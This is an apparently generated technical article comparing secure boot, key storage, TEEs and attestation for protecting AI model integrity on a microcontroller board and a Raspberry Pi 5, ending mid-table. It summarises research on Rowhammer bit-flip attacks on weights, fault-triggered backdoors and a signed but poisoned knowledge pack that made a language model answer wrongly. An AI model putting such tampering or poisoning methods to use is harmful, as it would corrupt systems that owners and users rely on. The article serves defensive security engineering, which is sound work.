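# Comparing hardware trust anchors for the integrity of AI models on IoT devices

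## How a model is stored on a device and what a trust anchor does

The Internet of Things (IoT) refers loosely to small networked devices that sense or control something, such as cameras, electricity meters, heart monitors and factory sensors. Many of them now run machine-learning models locally instead of sending data to a server, which cuts delay, keeps private data on the device and works without a connection. A model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, that are set by training on larger computers. The device combines the weights with each new input to compute an answer, a step called inference. Anyone who changes the weights changes the answers, while the program that uses them keeps running as before.

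Model integrity means that the weights, structure and settings a device uses are the ones its owner approved, unchanged and current. Owners protect it with trust anchors. A trust anchor, or root of trust, is a hardware part or fixed code that other security checks rely on and that nothing else checks. Chip makers put it where tampering is hardest: in read-only memory, in fuses that can be burned only once, or in a separate security chip. Whether it makes sense to treat these anchors as alternatives, as published comparisons often do, depends on what each one does and where the device stores the model.

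### Two reference devices

Device A is the NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a development board built around a microcontroller, a low-power chip with its own processor and memory. STMicroelectronics' product page, *STM32L552ZE*, lists an Arm Cortex-M33 processor at 110 MHz, 512 KB of flash (storage that keeps its data when the power is off) and 256 KB of SRAM (working memory, which is erased when the power is off). In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) ran a 76.375 KB image classifier on this board, which took 1.16 seconds per image. The chip uses TrustZone, Arm's scheme for splitting a processor into an isolated Secure World and an ordinary Normal World. The team gave 64 KB of working memory to the Secure World and 192 KB to the Normal World.

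The chip's datasheet, STMicroelectronics' *STM32L552xx* (2020), lists one memory bank of 192 KB and one of 64 KB. But *System security*, a chapter of the chip's reference manual, explains that software can mark either bank as secure or non-secure in blocks of 256 bytes. When Kiri and colleagues write that the whole classifier does not fit in the Secure World, they mean the 64 KB they assigned to it. An owner could assign more by taking memory from the ordinary program, so a comparison that gives 64 KB as the hardware limit is wrong.

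Device B is a Raspberry Pi 5, a Linux computer the size of a bank card. Raspberry Pi specifies four Cortex-A76 cores at 2.4 GHz, 1 to 16 GB of memory and a microSD card slot. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, used the 16 GB version without a network connection to answer questions with Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights. The median answer took 22 seconds with three passages of reference text in the prompt. Qwen's published files use 16 bits per weight and total 6.8 GB. LM Studio Community's conversion, *Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct-GGUF*, stores most weights in about 4 bits, which shrinks the model to 1.93 GB, some 25,000 times the size of Device A's classifier. Loading it would leave little or no memory for an operating system on a board with 1 or 2 GB.

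### From file to working memory

The simplest way to store a model on a microcontroller is to compile it into the firmware, the program image that the chip runs. A conversion tool turns the trained model into an array of bytes in the source code, and the build tools place that array in flash next to the instructions. Any check on the firmware then also covers the weights, but every new model requires a new firmware release.

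A developer who expects to update the model frequently can store it in its own flash partition, a reserved range of addresses that the firmware reads at run time. The developer can then update the model without changing the program. The program's signature stays valid whatever the partition contains, so the model needs a separate check. Kiri and colleagues use such a check on Device A. They store the inference code and the model in flash that ordinary software can access, and a hash covering both in storage that only the Secure World can access.

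On Device B the model is a file. A program such as llama.cpp, an open-source inference engine, opens it by name, and any process with permission to write to the folder can put a different file under that name. Scripts and command lines outside the file also contain settings that affect the output. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the temperature (the degree of randomness in choosing words) to 0, limited the context to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), and used a prompt that told the model to answer only from the numbered passages. Model integrity includes these settings, but a check on the model file alone misses them.

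Inference often uses a copy of the model, which may be stored in a different place from the original. Device A can read plain weights straight from flash, which saves working memory, and Kiri and colleagues left 37.75 KB of their classifier there. They encrypted the other 38.625 KB, the last three layers of the network, which had to go into SRAM because the processor can calculate only with decrypted numbers. Device B loads its weights into main memory because a microSD card is too slow to reread for every word. The card slot's fastest mode reads at most 104 MB per second, so one pass over 1.93 GB takes nearly 19 seconds at best. Some devices add an accelerator, a processor built for neural-network arithmetic, and the weights may then have to move again. Kiri and colleagues point out that the Normal World typically manages the accelerator on low-end chips, which limits what a design confined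 to the Secure World can use.

Each copy creates a check-to-use gap, the time between checking data and using it, in which the data can change. Verifying the file on the card does not show whether the copy in memory changes later.

### Hashes, codes, signatures and keys

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits (32 bytes) for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A device can therefore detect any change to a 2 GB model by recomputing its hash and comparing the result with a stored 32-byte value. A hash recorded for this kind of comparison is called a measurement. However, anyone can compute a hash, so the expected value must be stored where an attacker cannot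 write, because an attacker who overwrites the model could also overwrite a value stored next to it.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that depends on both the data and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid tag for altered data. MACs are quick to compute, which suits small chips. But checking a tag requires the same key as making one, so an attacker who reads the key out of one device can forge models for it, and for every other device if the manufacturer gave them all the same key.

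A digital signature removes that problem by using a pair of keys. The owner signs the hash of the model with a secret key that never leaves the owner's premises, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to make signatures. A device that only checks signatures therefore doesn't need to store a secret, but an attacker must not be able to substitute another public key. Storing a hash of the public key in one-time programmable memory (OTP), which is on-chip memory such as fuses that can be written only once, is enough to prevent this.

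Signatures take more computation than MACs, and the difference is noticeable on Device A. Its chip lacks the accelerators for encryption and public-key arithmetic that STMicroelectronics includes in the related STM32L562, so Device A does this work in software. Kiri and colleagues measured 230 milliseconds to produce one signature and 457 milliseconds for the call that checks and records a signed permission.

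Encryption hides data from anyone without the key, but many common forms of it do not reveal whether the data has been changed. STMicroelectronics' *Getting started with STM32CubeL5 TFM application*, the manual for the company's security software on this chip family, describes three separate protections for each firmware update. A SHA-256 hash detects corruption, a signature establishes where the image came from, and AES encryption keeps its contents private in transit. A vendor's phrase such as "encrypted model storage" may refer only to the encryption.

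A valid signature shows only that the holder of the key signed these exact bytes at some time. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested signature checks on Device B with signed "knowledge packs", bundles of reference documents that the language model uses. Checking the signature and all the hashes took about 4.4 milliseconds, and the device rejected a pack with an altered passage. But these checks alone accepted six of nine attacks that a stricter verifier refused after also checking version number, expiry date, revoked keys and compatibility. One attack that can get past the simpler checks is rollback, in which an attacker reinstalls an old, validly signed version that the publisher has since replaced. The stricter verifier still accepted a pack with planted false passages when it was signed with the publisher's own key, and the model then answered none of 30 questions correctly, though it had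 answered them all correctly before. The experiment tested documents, not weights, but the same reasoning applies to a model sabotaged during training, which can still carry a valid signature.

### The four jobs of a trust anchor

A trust anchor can check a model or its software before it runs, keep a secret, isolate execution, and report to others what the device has loaded.

In secure boot, each start-up stage verifies the signature of the next before running it, beginning with code that nobody can change. A device that has to decrypt a model or prove its identity also needs to keep a key secret. Some devices hold their keys in fuses. Others use a secure element, a separate tamper-resistant chip that uses keys without releasing them, or a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standardised component that also records measurements and signs reports of them. A physical unclonable function (PUF),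 a circuit whose response depends on random manufacturing differences, lets a chip regenerate its key at each start instead of storing it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides isolation in a part of the processor that hardware separates from the ordinary operating system. On Arm chips, TEEs are usually based on TrustZone. In attestation, the device sends a signed report of its measurements to a verifier, another party that compares them with the expected values. Kiri and colleagues stress that plain attestation covers the software installed on a device and guarantees nothing about what the device computes afterwards.

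A trust anchor's functions depend on one another. According to the security chapter of Device A's manual, the firmware that runs after a reset first divides the chip into secure and non-secure parts. If an attacker can replace that firmware, the isolation gives no protection, even if the hardware is sound. Kiri and colleagues therefore assume working secure boot and protected storage as the starting point for their design. Attestation needs a signing key that the software being reported on cannot read, and trustworthy code to take the measurements. STMicroelectronics supplies all of these functions as a single stack, with secure boot and secure update in unchangeable code and, above them, isolated services for cryptography, storage and attestation.

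The value of a trust anchor depends on how the model is protected, so a single ranking of anchors is dubious. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) compares TPMs, PUFs, hybrid designs and software-only protection on six criteria, including cost, scalability and support for model integrity. It concludes that PUF-based and hybrid anchors offer a promising balance for large fleets. But a PUF only yields a key or an identity. Code must still compare the model with an approved version, and something must protect that code. The survey also notes that a device with authentic chips may have been modified elsewhere. If the owner signs the model, the device needs no secret to check it, so a better place to hide secrets adds little to that check. It adds a good deal when the model is encrypted or a remote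 verifier wants proof of which device is answering.

Ranking trust anchors makes sense when they do the same job. Fuses, secure elements and PUFs are alternative ways to hold a key, so a buyer can compare their price and their resistance to an attacker who examines the chip under a microscope. Secure boot and a PUF are not alternatives, because secure boot checks software before it runs and a PUF supplies a key.

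### What devices A and B provide

Neither device does all four jobs as it comes out of the box.

| | Device A: NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q | Device B: Raspberry Pi 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 76.375 KB image classifier | 3-billion-weight language model, about 2 GB |
| Where the model rests | On-chip flash | File on a Linux filesystem |
| Check before running | Secure boot from a lockable start address | Secure boot from read-only memory, after set-up by the owner |
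| Keep a secret | Protected flash areas; 512 bytes of OTP | Device-unique secret in OTP, behind software protection |
| Isolate execution | TrustZone, after activation by the owner | Secure World without properly protected memory |
| Report to others | Possible through a Secure World service | No TPM on the board; the owner must add a means |

On Device A, the owner must first activate TrustZone by setting an option bit. A second bit permanently fixes the chip's start address. The chip can also hide a region of flash from later software until the next reset, once the boot code has finished with it, so the region is a good place for a key that only the boot code needs. STMicroelectronics supplies a secure boot example for this board, but its example of the complete stack, with storage and attestation services, targets a board with the sister chip. The feature list includes a 96-bit unique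 identifier but no PUF or secure element. The identifier is a serial number and should not count as a secret key.

Device B starts from code in the processor's read-only memory. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security architecture*, the owner generates a pair of keys and burns a hash of the public key into OTP. The board then accepts only a bootloader and a boot image that carry the right signatures. The boot image typically holds the Linux kernel, a small temporary filesystem and a description of the hardware. Linux mounts the main filesystem after these checks. A 2 GB model would normally be stored there, so the boot signature would not cover it. The owner can encrypt that filesystem with a passphrase derived from the secret in OTP, but the default cipher mode on the Pi 5, AES-XTS, attaches no authentication tag, so data tampered with on the card decrypts to garbage without an error.

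Isolation is the bigger gap. The processor has a Secure World, and the open-source project Trusted Firmware-A offers low-level firmware for it, but the project's documentation page *Raspberry Pi 5* states that "this port isn't secure". The chip does not seem to have a secure memory controller, so the Normal World can reach the memory that the Secure World uses. Both devices have TrustZone-capable cores and could look equivalent on their data sheets, but only Device A can use TrustZone for effective isolation.

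## Who can change the model, and at which point

Device A's TrustZone helps protect its owner against an attacker who has taken over the ordinary software, but not against someone who has stolen the owner's signing key. It may also do little against someone who opens the chip in a laboratory. Two products can both "protect model integrity" even if one stops a malicious program and the other stops a thief with a card reader. A comparison of trust anchors therefore has to begin with a threat statement that names the attacker, the attacker's means and the property that the anchor should preserve.

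### Four attacker profiles and a budget

*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2026) sorts attackers into four profiles by access. An attacker with query access (A1) can only choose inputs, for example by holding pictures in front of a camera, and see the model's outputs. An attacker with software control (A2) runs an application, a driver or the whole operating system, but not the code in the protected part of the device. An attacker with a captured device (A3) can read its storage, try its debug connections, measure its power use and try to cause simple physical faults. An attacker with laboratory access (A4) can also open the chip's package and probe the circuit.

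The attacker profiles do not form a strict order of increasing capability. An attacker who holds a device does not automatically control the code in its Secure World, and one with only software access can cause some physical faults. Oesch and colleagues cite CLKSCREW, a 2017 attack that broke a TrustZone implementation by abusing the processor's power-management controls.

They also insist that a meaningful security claim states the attacker's budget: how many queries or measurements, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices. The number of devices can decide a comparison, because one captured device is enough to attack a whole fleet that shares a MAC key. Equipment also varies in price and precision. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) describes disturbing the power supply or clock as cheap, and lasers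 as expensive but able to change a single bit.

### Integrity, secrecy, correct execution and bad models

Integrity and confidentiality are separate goals, and either can fail without the other. Anyone can download the language model on Device B, so its weights are not secret, but swapping them would still harm its owner. A thief who copies a private classifier from a captured Device A breaks its confidentiality without altering the model.

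Correct execution means that the device computes the right answer from the right weights. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, in which clock disturbances during the last step of the computation made the model assign every input to the same class. The weights stayed intact, so a hash of the model would still have matched.

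A model can also be bad when the owner approves it, even though its integrity is intact. Hommes and colleagues demonstrated this on a Cortex-M4 with image classifiers that contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. The trigger was a physical fault during inference, caused by an electromagnetic pulse or a dip in the supply voltage. Without the fault, the models behaved normally. Oesch and colleagues name behavioural testing as the main way to detect a backdoor in an official release, but warn that a finite set of test inputs cannot rule out an untried trigger. Even exhaustive input tests would miss the backdoor on the Cortex-M4, because its trigger is a fault and not an input. The attack is difficult, though, because someone must tamper with the model before approval and later get close to the device.

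No trust anchor can detect a bad model that carries a valid signature. The most each anchor can contribute to the other three properties is given below.

| Anchor | Integrity | Confidentiality | Correct execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Checks a model inside the signed image at start-up | Keeps unapproved software away from the keys | None |
| Key storage (fuses, secure element, TPM or PUF) | Supplies a key for a check that other code makes | Protects an encrypted model until the device decrypts it | None |
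| TEE | Protects the check and any weights held inside | Hides weights from ordinary software | Protects whatever part of the computation runs inside |
| Attestation | Reveals a change but cannot prevent it | Lets the owner withhold a key from an unapproved device | None in its plain form |

These are upper limits, and all of them assume an attacker who cannot mount laboratory attacks. In their table of defences, Oesch and colleagues list authenticated boot and updates as protection against software control and attacks on captured devices. They list TEEs as protection against software control but only some attacks on captured devices. They add that resisting laboratory attacks requires a physical protection boundary with its own justification.

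### Five points of attack

The simplest attack is to replace the model in storage, which on Device B requires only write permission or physical access to the microSD card. An attacker can also roll back to an older signed model, which passes a signature check, so only a version check can stop it.

An attacker who steals the signing key or slips a bad model into an official update needs no access to the device. Every device then accepts the model as genuine. Oesch and colleagues treat these cases separately because their analysis of captured devices assumes a trustworthy owner and release process.

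The last two points come after the device has checked the model. An attacker can exploit the check-to-use gap by changing the weights in working memory or while the processor is reading them. The attacker can also forge the result without changing the model, for instance by controlling the ordinary program that passes the classifier's answer to a door lock. Attacks on boot code can give an attacker access to several of these points at once.

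The table shows which profile can reach which point on a device without specific protection.

| Point of attack | Query access (A1) | Software control (A2) | Captured device (A3) | Laboratory (A4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement in storage | No | Yes, if ordinary software can write to the model's location | Yes, through a removable card or open debug port | Yes |
| Rollback | No | Yes, with an old signed copy | Yes, also by restoring an old copy of the whole card | Yes |
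| Stolen signing key or bad official update | Outside the device | Outside the device, unless software can read a shared MAC key | Outside the device, unless the device holds a shared MAC key | As for a captured device, with better means of extracting a key |
| Change in working memory or during a read | No | Yes, by writing directly or, on susceptible memory, by flipping bits | Sometimes, with voltage or electromagnetic faults | Yes, down to single bits |
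| Forged result | No, though a misleading input can fool an intact model | Yes, if ordinary software handles the result | Yes, by faults or by replacing what the device sends | Yes |

A "yes" in the row for working memory matters because a few wrong bits can be more than a model can tolerate. Experiments since 2020 show that this is often the case when the attacker chooses the bits.

### Flipping bits in main memory

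A bit-flip attack changes chosen bits of the stored weights so that the model misbehaves. Most of these attacks rely on Rowhammer, a weakness of DRAM, which computers such as Device B use as main memory. DRAM holds each bit as a small electric charge, and accessing one row of cells very frequently can drain charge from the neighbouring rows. This lets a program alter memory that it has no permission to write.

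*DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) describes a Rowhammer attack on models with 8-bit weights, run on an Intel PC with DDR3, an older type of memory. The attacker ran an ordinary program on the same machine and knew all the weights. Flipping 100 random bits lowered the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-20 by less than 1%, while flipping 21 chosen bits lowered it from 90.70% to 10.92%, about the level of random guessing among ten classes. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, 2 to 24 chosen flips were enough. Finding the weak memory cells took about five hours per bank but was done in advance, and the attack itself took less than ten minutes. The attack also depended on how many weak cells the memory had. When the team assumed that only one in a thousand of them existed, it fell short on two of the four models tested.

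A network can be unsafe even if changing almost any one of its parameters is harmless. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines, by calculation and without hardware, whether an attacker who may change any one parameter can make a network violate a requirement it otherwise meets. For 8-bit networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, the paper proves an average of 98.0% to 99.9% of the parameters harmless, depending on the requirement. But one harmful parameter is enough to fail a task, and the networks failed 133 of 165. They passed 14, and the remaining 18 ran out of time. In small digit classifiers, one flipped bit changed the answer in 69 of 120 cases. The proofs show that harmful flips exist, but not that an attacker can produce them on a given memory chip.

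Keeping a model's weights secret now gives much less protection against bit-flip attacks. Earlier attacks needed the weights to find the right bits, but *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs the model's architecture but not its weights or any test data. Compressed models store nearly all their weights as small integers but keep a few numbers at higher precision, such as the constants that a layer adds to its sums. An attacker who knows the architecture can tell where these numbers are. One random flip among them reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet18 by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with a median of zero for a flip among the ordinary weights.

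The team first simulated the attack, assuming that every chosen bit flips. Each of the ten models fell to the accuracy of random guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips. The team then carried out the attack on a real Intel server with DDR4 memory, where it took 24 to 32 seconds after the preparation. The table compares some of these results with those from 2020.

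| Source | Model and task | Bits flipped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | MobileNet-V2, photographs in 1,000 classes | 2 | 72.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Yao and colleagues | VGG-16, small images in 10 classes | 13 | 93.2% | 10.8% | 10% |
| Yao and colleagues | ResNet-50, photographs in 1,000 classes | 23 | 75.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Abumandour and colleagues | DS-CNN, spoken commands | 2.4 | 92.0% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
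| Abumandour and colleagues | MobileNetV1, detecting people in pictures | 5.3 | 85.4% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Abumandour and colleagues | ResNet50, small images in 10 classes | 10.0 | 96.1% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| Abumandour and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, exam questions | 129.7 | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Abumandour and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, exam questions | 128.5 | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The 2020 flip count is the smallest that the search found. The 2026 flip count is the average number of flips per run on the server that landed on the sensitive values, and the 2026 accuracy is the median over runs. The language models received far more flips than they needed. In simulation, the median successful run against Qwen2.5-1.5B took 24 flips.

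The test on real hardware used a vulnerable machine, with 37.4 flippable bits per million in the part of its memory that the team mapped. The team tested a rate several thousand times lower, 0.01 flippable bits per million, only in simulation, and reports that the attack still succeeded in up to 84% of runs.

A backdoor is harder to notice than a loss of accuracy. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) planted one by flipping bits in main memory, on an Intel processor whose built-in graphics unit ran the model from the same memory. Averaged over three image classifiers in two number formats, the altered models gave the attacker's chosen answer on 88.9% of inputs with the trigger and still classified 86.3% of ordinary inputs correctly. The attacker must be able to pause the inference program, which Linux normally allows only to the same user account or an administrator. Such an attacker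 could often overwrite the model file, but changing the model in memory leaves the file on disk intact, so it passes every check.

### What the results mean for the two devices

Device B has the kind of memory these attacks need and runs a language model from the same family as one of the victim models, but its memory chips may not be equally vulnerable. For example, among NVIDIA graphics cards, *GPUHammer* (2025) reports eight bit flips on the A6000 and none on the A100 or RTX 3080.

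There is little evidence that bit flips threaten models on the Raspberry Pi. *OpenGL GPU-Based Rowhammer Attack (Work in Progress)* (2025) reports an average of 1,024 flips over five runs, each longer than 20 hours. According to the paper, runs this long were needed to get past the board's error correction. The experiment counted flips in its own test data and did not attack a model. The affected rows came in evenly spaced blocks of 32, which might reflect the layout of the memory or a measurement error. A threat statement for Device B should therefore list bit flips as possible, but nobody has shown them to be a practical way to attack its language model. The attacker would also first need to run a program on the board, which is already a serious breach on a board that does only one job.

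Device A has no DRAM, so Rowhammer does not apply to it, but physical faults do. In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) aimed a laser at the flash of a Cortex-M3 microcontroller while it ran a digit classifier with 620 weights. They allowed up to 20 changed bits. Changing five cut accuracy from 92% to 39%, and changing ten cut it to 25%, after which further faults made no difference.

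The laser changed each value only as the processor read it. The stored copy stayed correct, so a hash of it taken before or after the attack would match. But the attack fits the laboratory profile, because the team had milled open the chip's package, knew all the weights, and had modified the program to signal when to fire each pulse. They describe themselves as evaluators simulating a worst case, and say the main obstacle to attacking other chips is working out how each one organises its flash.

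Cheaper fault attacks need less access and usually give the attacker less control. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier physical attacks on neural networks in embedded hardware, of which 15 aimed to cause wrong answers and two to steal the model. None let the attacker freely choose which wrong answer the model gave. In one, electromagnetic pulses corrupted weights in permanent storage and cut accuracy by up to 40%. The list includes attacks on the Cortex-M3 and M4 but not on the Cortex-M33 in Device A, so the risk to that chip is inferred from related chips.

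### Writing the threat statement

A usable threat model specifies the property to protect, the attacker's profile, knowledge and budget, the points of attack it covers, and what it assumes to be safe. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024), which presents a protective encoding for weights, is a good example. Its attacker knows every weight, can run ordinary programs on the device and can flip any chosen bit in data memory. The paper assumes that the routine that decodes the weights is safe because programs typically sit in flash. Readers can test this assumption because it is stated. It fails on Device B, where Linux copies programs into main memory before running them. On a microcontroller it holds against Rowhammer, but not against a laser, which can alter what the processor reads from flash.

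For Device A, an owner worried about malicious software might write:

The classifier and its inference code stay approved, unchanged and current even if an attacker knows the weights and controls all Normal World software for any length of time, as long as the attacker has no physical access to the board. This assumes that the signing key is safe and the approved model is sound. Changes to the result after inference are out of scope.

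Under this assumption about the attacker, the model's integrity depends mainly on the Secure World, because it holds the expected hash. A PUF adds little because there is no secret on the device to protect. If the attacker instead has one board and a laser bench, checking the stored model is not enough.

An owner who leaves Device B in a public place might write:

The language model and its settings stay approved, unchanged and current even if an attacker has one board for a day, with a card reader and a laptop, and then puts it back. The attacker knows the weights but has no signing key. Physical faults in the chip and network attacks are out of scope.

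This attacker can change the card's contents while the board is off. The model's integrity therefore depends mainly on whether the checks that begin in the Pi's read-only memory also cover the 2 GB model file and the scripts that set its options. The Pi's unprotected Secure World hardly affects the outcome, although it is the board's largest gap on a feature list.

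## Secure boot: checking the model before it runs

Secure boot runs a series of checks called a chain of trust. These checks protect a model only if one of them covers the model, and on many devices none does.

### From read-only code to the application

Arm's *Platform Security Model 1.1* (2023), a set of security requirements for connected devices, describes the sequence in general terms. Chips differ in detail, but a typical start-up runs like this:

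1. After a reset, the processor starts at a fixed address in the boot ROM, read-only memory that the manufacturer fills when making the chip.
2. The boot ROM code finds the next program, the bootloader, together with the owner's public key and a signature. It hashes the key and compares the result with the hash in OTP. If they differ, start-up stops.
3. The code hashes the bootloader, checks the signature on that hash with the public key, and refuses a version older than a stored minimum.
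4. The bootloader makes the same checks on the images that follow, usually the Secure World's firmware and then the first program of the Normal World.
5. The application starts.

Arm recommends keeping the boot ROM small and simple, because nobody can fix an error in it after the chip is made, and putting the complicated work in the bootloader, which the owner can update. The signature must cover the version number and critical settings, such as the program's entry point, as well as the code. Otherwise an attacker could leave the signed code intact and make the processor start running it at the wrong place.

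Storing only a hash of the key in OTP lets manufacturers use long keys without taking up much OTP space. In *Secure Boot 2*, a thread on Espressif's forum, AlberK asked why the company's ESP32 microcontroller uses 3,072-bit RSA keys when elliptic-curve keys are much shorter. The reply was that the chip's hardware checks RSA signatures more than ten times faster, and that the long key is stored in ordinary flash.

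Arm's list of components that a device must verify runs from the bootloader to the program that loads ordinary applications, and it does not include models. Arm does ask each stage to verify the next stage's data, so a careful developer could treat the model as part of that data. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) describes a chain of verification for the company's RP2350 microcontroller that ends at the same point, where the user's software starts.

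A serious failure is possible if the device verifies its firmware but the firmware then loads an unchecked model. On Device A, this happens when the model has its own flash partition and the firmware reads it without a separate check. On Device B, it happens by default because the model file is outside the signed boot image. If an attacker swaps the file on the card, the board still accepts its genuine boot image, and llama.cpp loads the attacker's model.

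Checking the model helps only if the code that does the check, and the key or hash it relies on, are both inside the signed part of the chain. Device B's owner might write a script that hashes the model file before llama.cpp starts. If the script is on the main filesystem, an attacker who can change the model file can also edit the script or replace llama.cpp.

Checking the wrong files is also an easy mistake. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis signed their knowledge packs but not the language model. They published the model's hashes with their data so that others could repeat the experiment, which helps researchers choose the right file but doesn't stop someone from swapping the model on the card.

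### Four ways to bring the model into the chain

A model compiled into the firmware needs no additional code and no second signature. The main drawback is the size of each update. Banegas, Zandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices*, put the time to send 50 KB over a low-power radio link at 30 to 60 seconds. At that speed, Device A's classifier alone would take 45 to 90 seconds, and the rest of the firmware would have to be sent with it.

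This placement can still fail on chips that keep their firmware in a separate flash chip. Raspberry Pi warns that an attacker who holds the device could let the original flash pass the signature check and then switch to another flash chip. The RP2350 can either run firmware directly from external flash or first copy it into its 520 KB of internal memory, according to IOActive (2025), a security company that examined the chip. Copying the image and then checking the copy prevents this attack, and a 76 KB classifier leaves plenty of room in that memory. Device A's flash is on the chip, so this swap does not apply to it.

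The owner can store the model in its own partition and sign it separately from the firmware. The bootloader or the verified firmware then checks that signature before the device uses the weights. The device has to check one more signature, but updates are smaller, and the people who train models can have their own key, which limits the damage if that key leaks.

However, the owner now has to keep the signed firmware and the signed model compatible. A new classifier may expect images scaled differently from those the old firmware supplies, in which case both signatures will pass but the answers will be wrong. SUIT, an internet standard for updating small devices, lets the publisher state conditions that a device must meet before it installs an update. It is also sensible to check the model partition at every start, because a check made only when the model arrives will miss anything written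 to flash afterwards.

A manifest is a list of files with their hashes, and the owner signs only the list. Banegas and colleagues measured a minimal SUIT manifest at 419 bytes and its signature at 64 bytes, for firmware of 52,485 bytes. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust from CHIPS Alliance, uses a related structure for boot code. Its ROM compares a hash of the public keys with a value stored in fuses, and a table of contents points to the firmware images. For models, the main advantage is that one signature can cover the weights, the prompt and the settings, all of which matter on Device B. An update then consists of the changed files and a new signed list.

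The additional code can be a burden on a microcontroller. *TinyML Security* (2024) reports that a SUIT implementation takes about 55 KB with its network stack and cryptography, roughly a tenth of Device A's flash. The same paper describes Minerva, a system that updates models on small devices using a manifest with checksums but no signature. The checksums catch transmission errors but do not stop an attacker, who can recompute them.

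A manifest can also fail to protect a model because of how the signature check is set up. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes signature checks for models on servers, using a format from the Open Source Security Foundation that signs a hash of each file. Its "warn" mode reports a bad signature but starts the model anyway, so according to the paper it provides no integrity guarantee. Some signatures in this format depend on a public online log, so a device without a network connection, like Device B in Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's experiment, needs the version that uses a stored key or certificate. Loading a file that the manifest does not list is another error, because a check that goes through the list will miss it.

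Unlike a hash tree, the other placements check the model only once and assume that later reads return the same data. That assumption is weak on Device B because llama.cpp maps the model file into memory by default, and Linux may drop parts of it when memory runs short and read them from the card again. Hashing the whole file at start-up does not check the second read.

Linux has a feature for this called dm-verity. It divides a read-only partition into 4 KB blocks and stores a 32-byte hash of each one. It then groups those hashes into blocks, hashes those blocks, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. Device B's 1.93 GB model has about 471,000 blocks, which need about 3,700 blocks of hashes, then 29, then one. The whole tree takes about 15 MB, less than 1% of the model's size. When a program reads a block, the kernel hashes it and follows the tree up to the root, skipping any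 part it has already checked and still holds in memory. A changed block causes a read error.

The root hash has to come from the signed boot image or carry its own signature. If it is stored on the writable part of the card, an attacker can replace the model, the hash tree and the root hash together. The owner must also rebuild the tree for each update, because changing one bit of the model changes the root hash. An option that logs corrupted blocks and lets the read continue has the same flaw as the "warn" mode. Even with the right settings, a worn or altered card can interrupt the assistant mid-answer. dm-verity also checks only data read from the card, not the copy in main memory.

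The choice looks different on the two devices:

| Placement | What the owner signs for a new model | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the firmware image | The whole firmware | Good if models rarely change | Poor: the board would have to hold 2 GB in memory before Linux starts |
| Separate signed partition | The model | Good if models change often | Works if the signed boot image contains the check |
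| Signed manifest | The list of hashes | Worthwhile if there are several files | Good: covers settings and prompts as well |
| Hash tree | The root hash | Impractical: the processor reads flash directly, with no kernel in between | Good: rechecks data that Linux reads again |

Under the threat statement in which Device B is left in a public place for a day, the strongest of these options is a hash tree over a partition that holds the model, llama.cpp and the scripts, with the root hash in the signed boot image.

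### How long the check takes

Apart from reading the data, the check has two parts, and the time is

T = T_sig + S / R

where T_sig is the time for one signature check, S the size of the model and R the hashing rate. Only the second part grows with the model. Microchip's *Software ECDSA Verification*, a chip maker's guide, splits the work in the same way and gives 195 processor cycles per byte for its own hashing software. At one cycle per instruction, a chip that runs 16 million instructions a second would need about 3 seconds to hash 250 KB.

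Better code is much faster than that. *A slice of security for the Raspberry Pi Pico*, by the cryptographic software company wolfSSL, gives measurements for the RP2350, which has the same type of processor core as Device A but runs at 150 MHz. The chip hashed 2.3 MB per second with SHA-256 and checked an elliptic-curve signature in 10.6 milliseconds. Scaled to Device A's 110 MHz, that becomes 1.7 MB per second and 14 milliseconds. Checking the 76 KB classifier would then take 60 milliseconds (14 for the signature and 46 for the hash), about a twentieth of the time for one inference.

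With this library, hashing takes longer than the signature check, even for a small model. The signature check takes most of the time when its code is slow. Kiri and colleagues timed a 457-millisecond call on Device A. That call may do more than check a signature, but if it is a fair guide, hashing and the signature check together take about 500 milliseconds, nine-tenths of it for the signature.

Checking the signature and hashing the model take equally long when the model size is T_sig multiplied by R. For larger models, hashing takes longer.

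| Source | Hardware | Elliptic-curve signature check | SHA-256 rate | Equal at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolfSSL | RP2350 at 150 MHz, software | 10.6 ms | 2.3 MB/s | about 25 KB |
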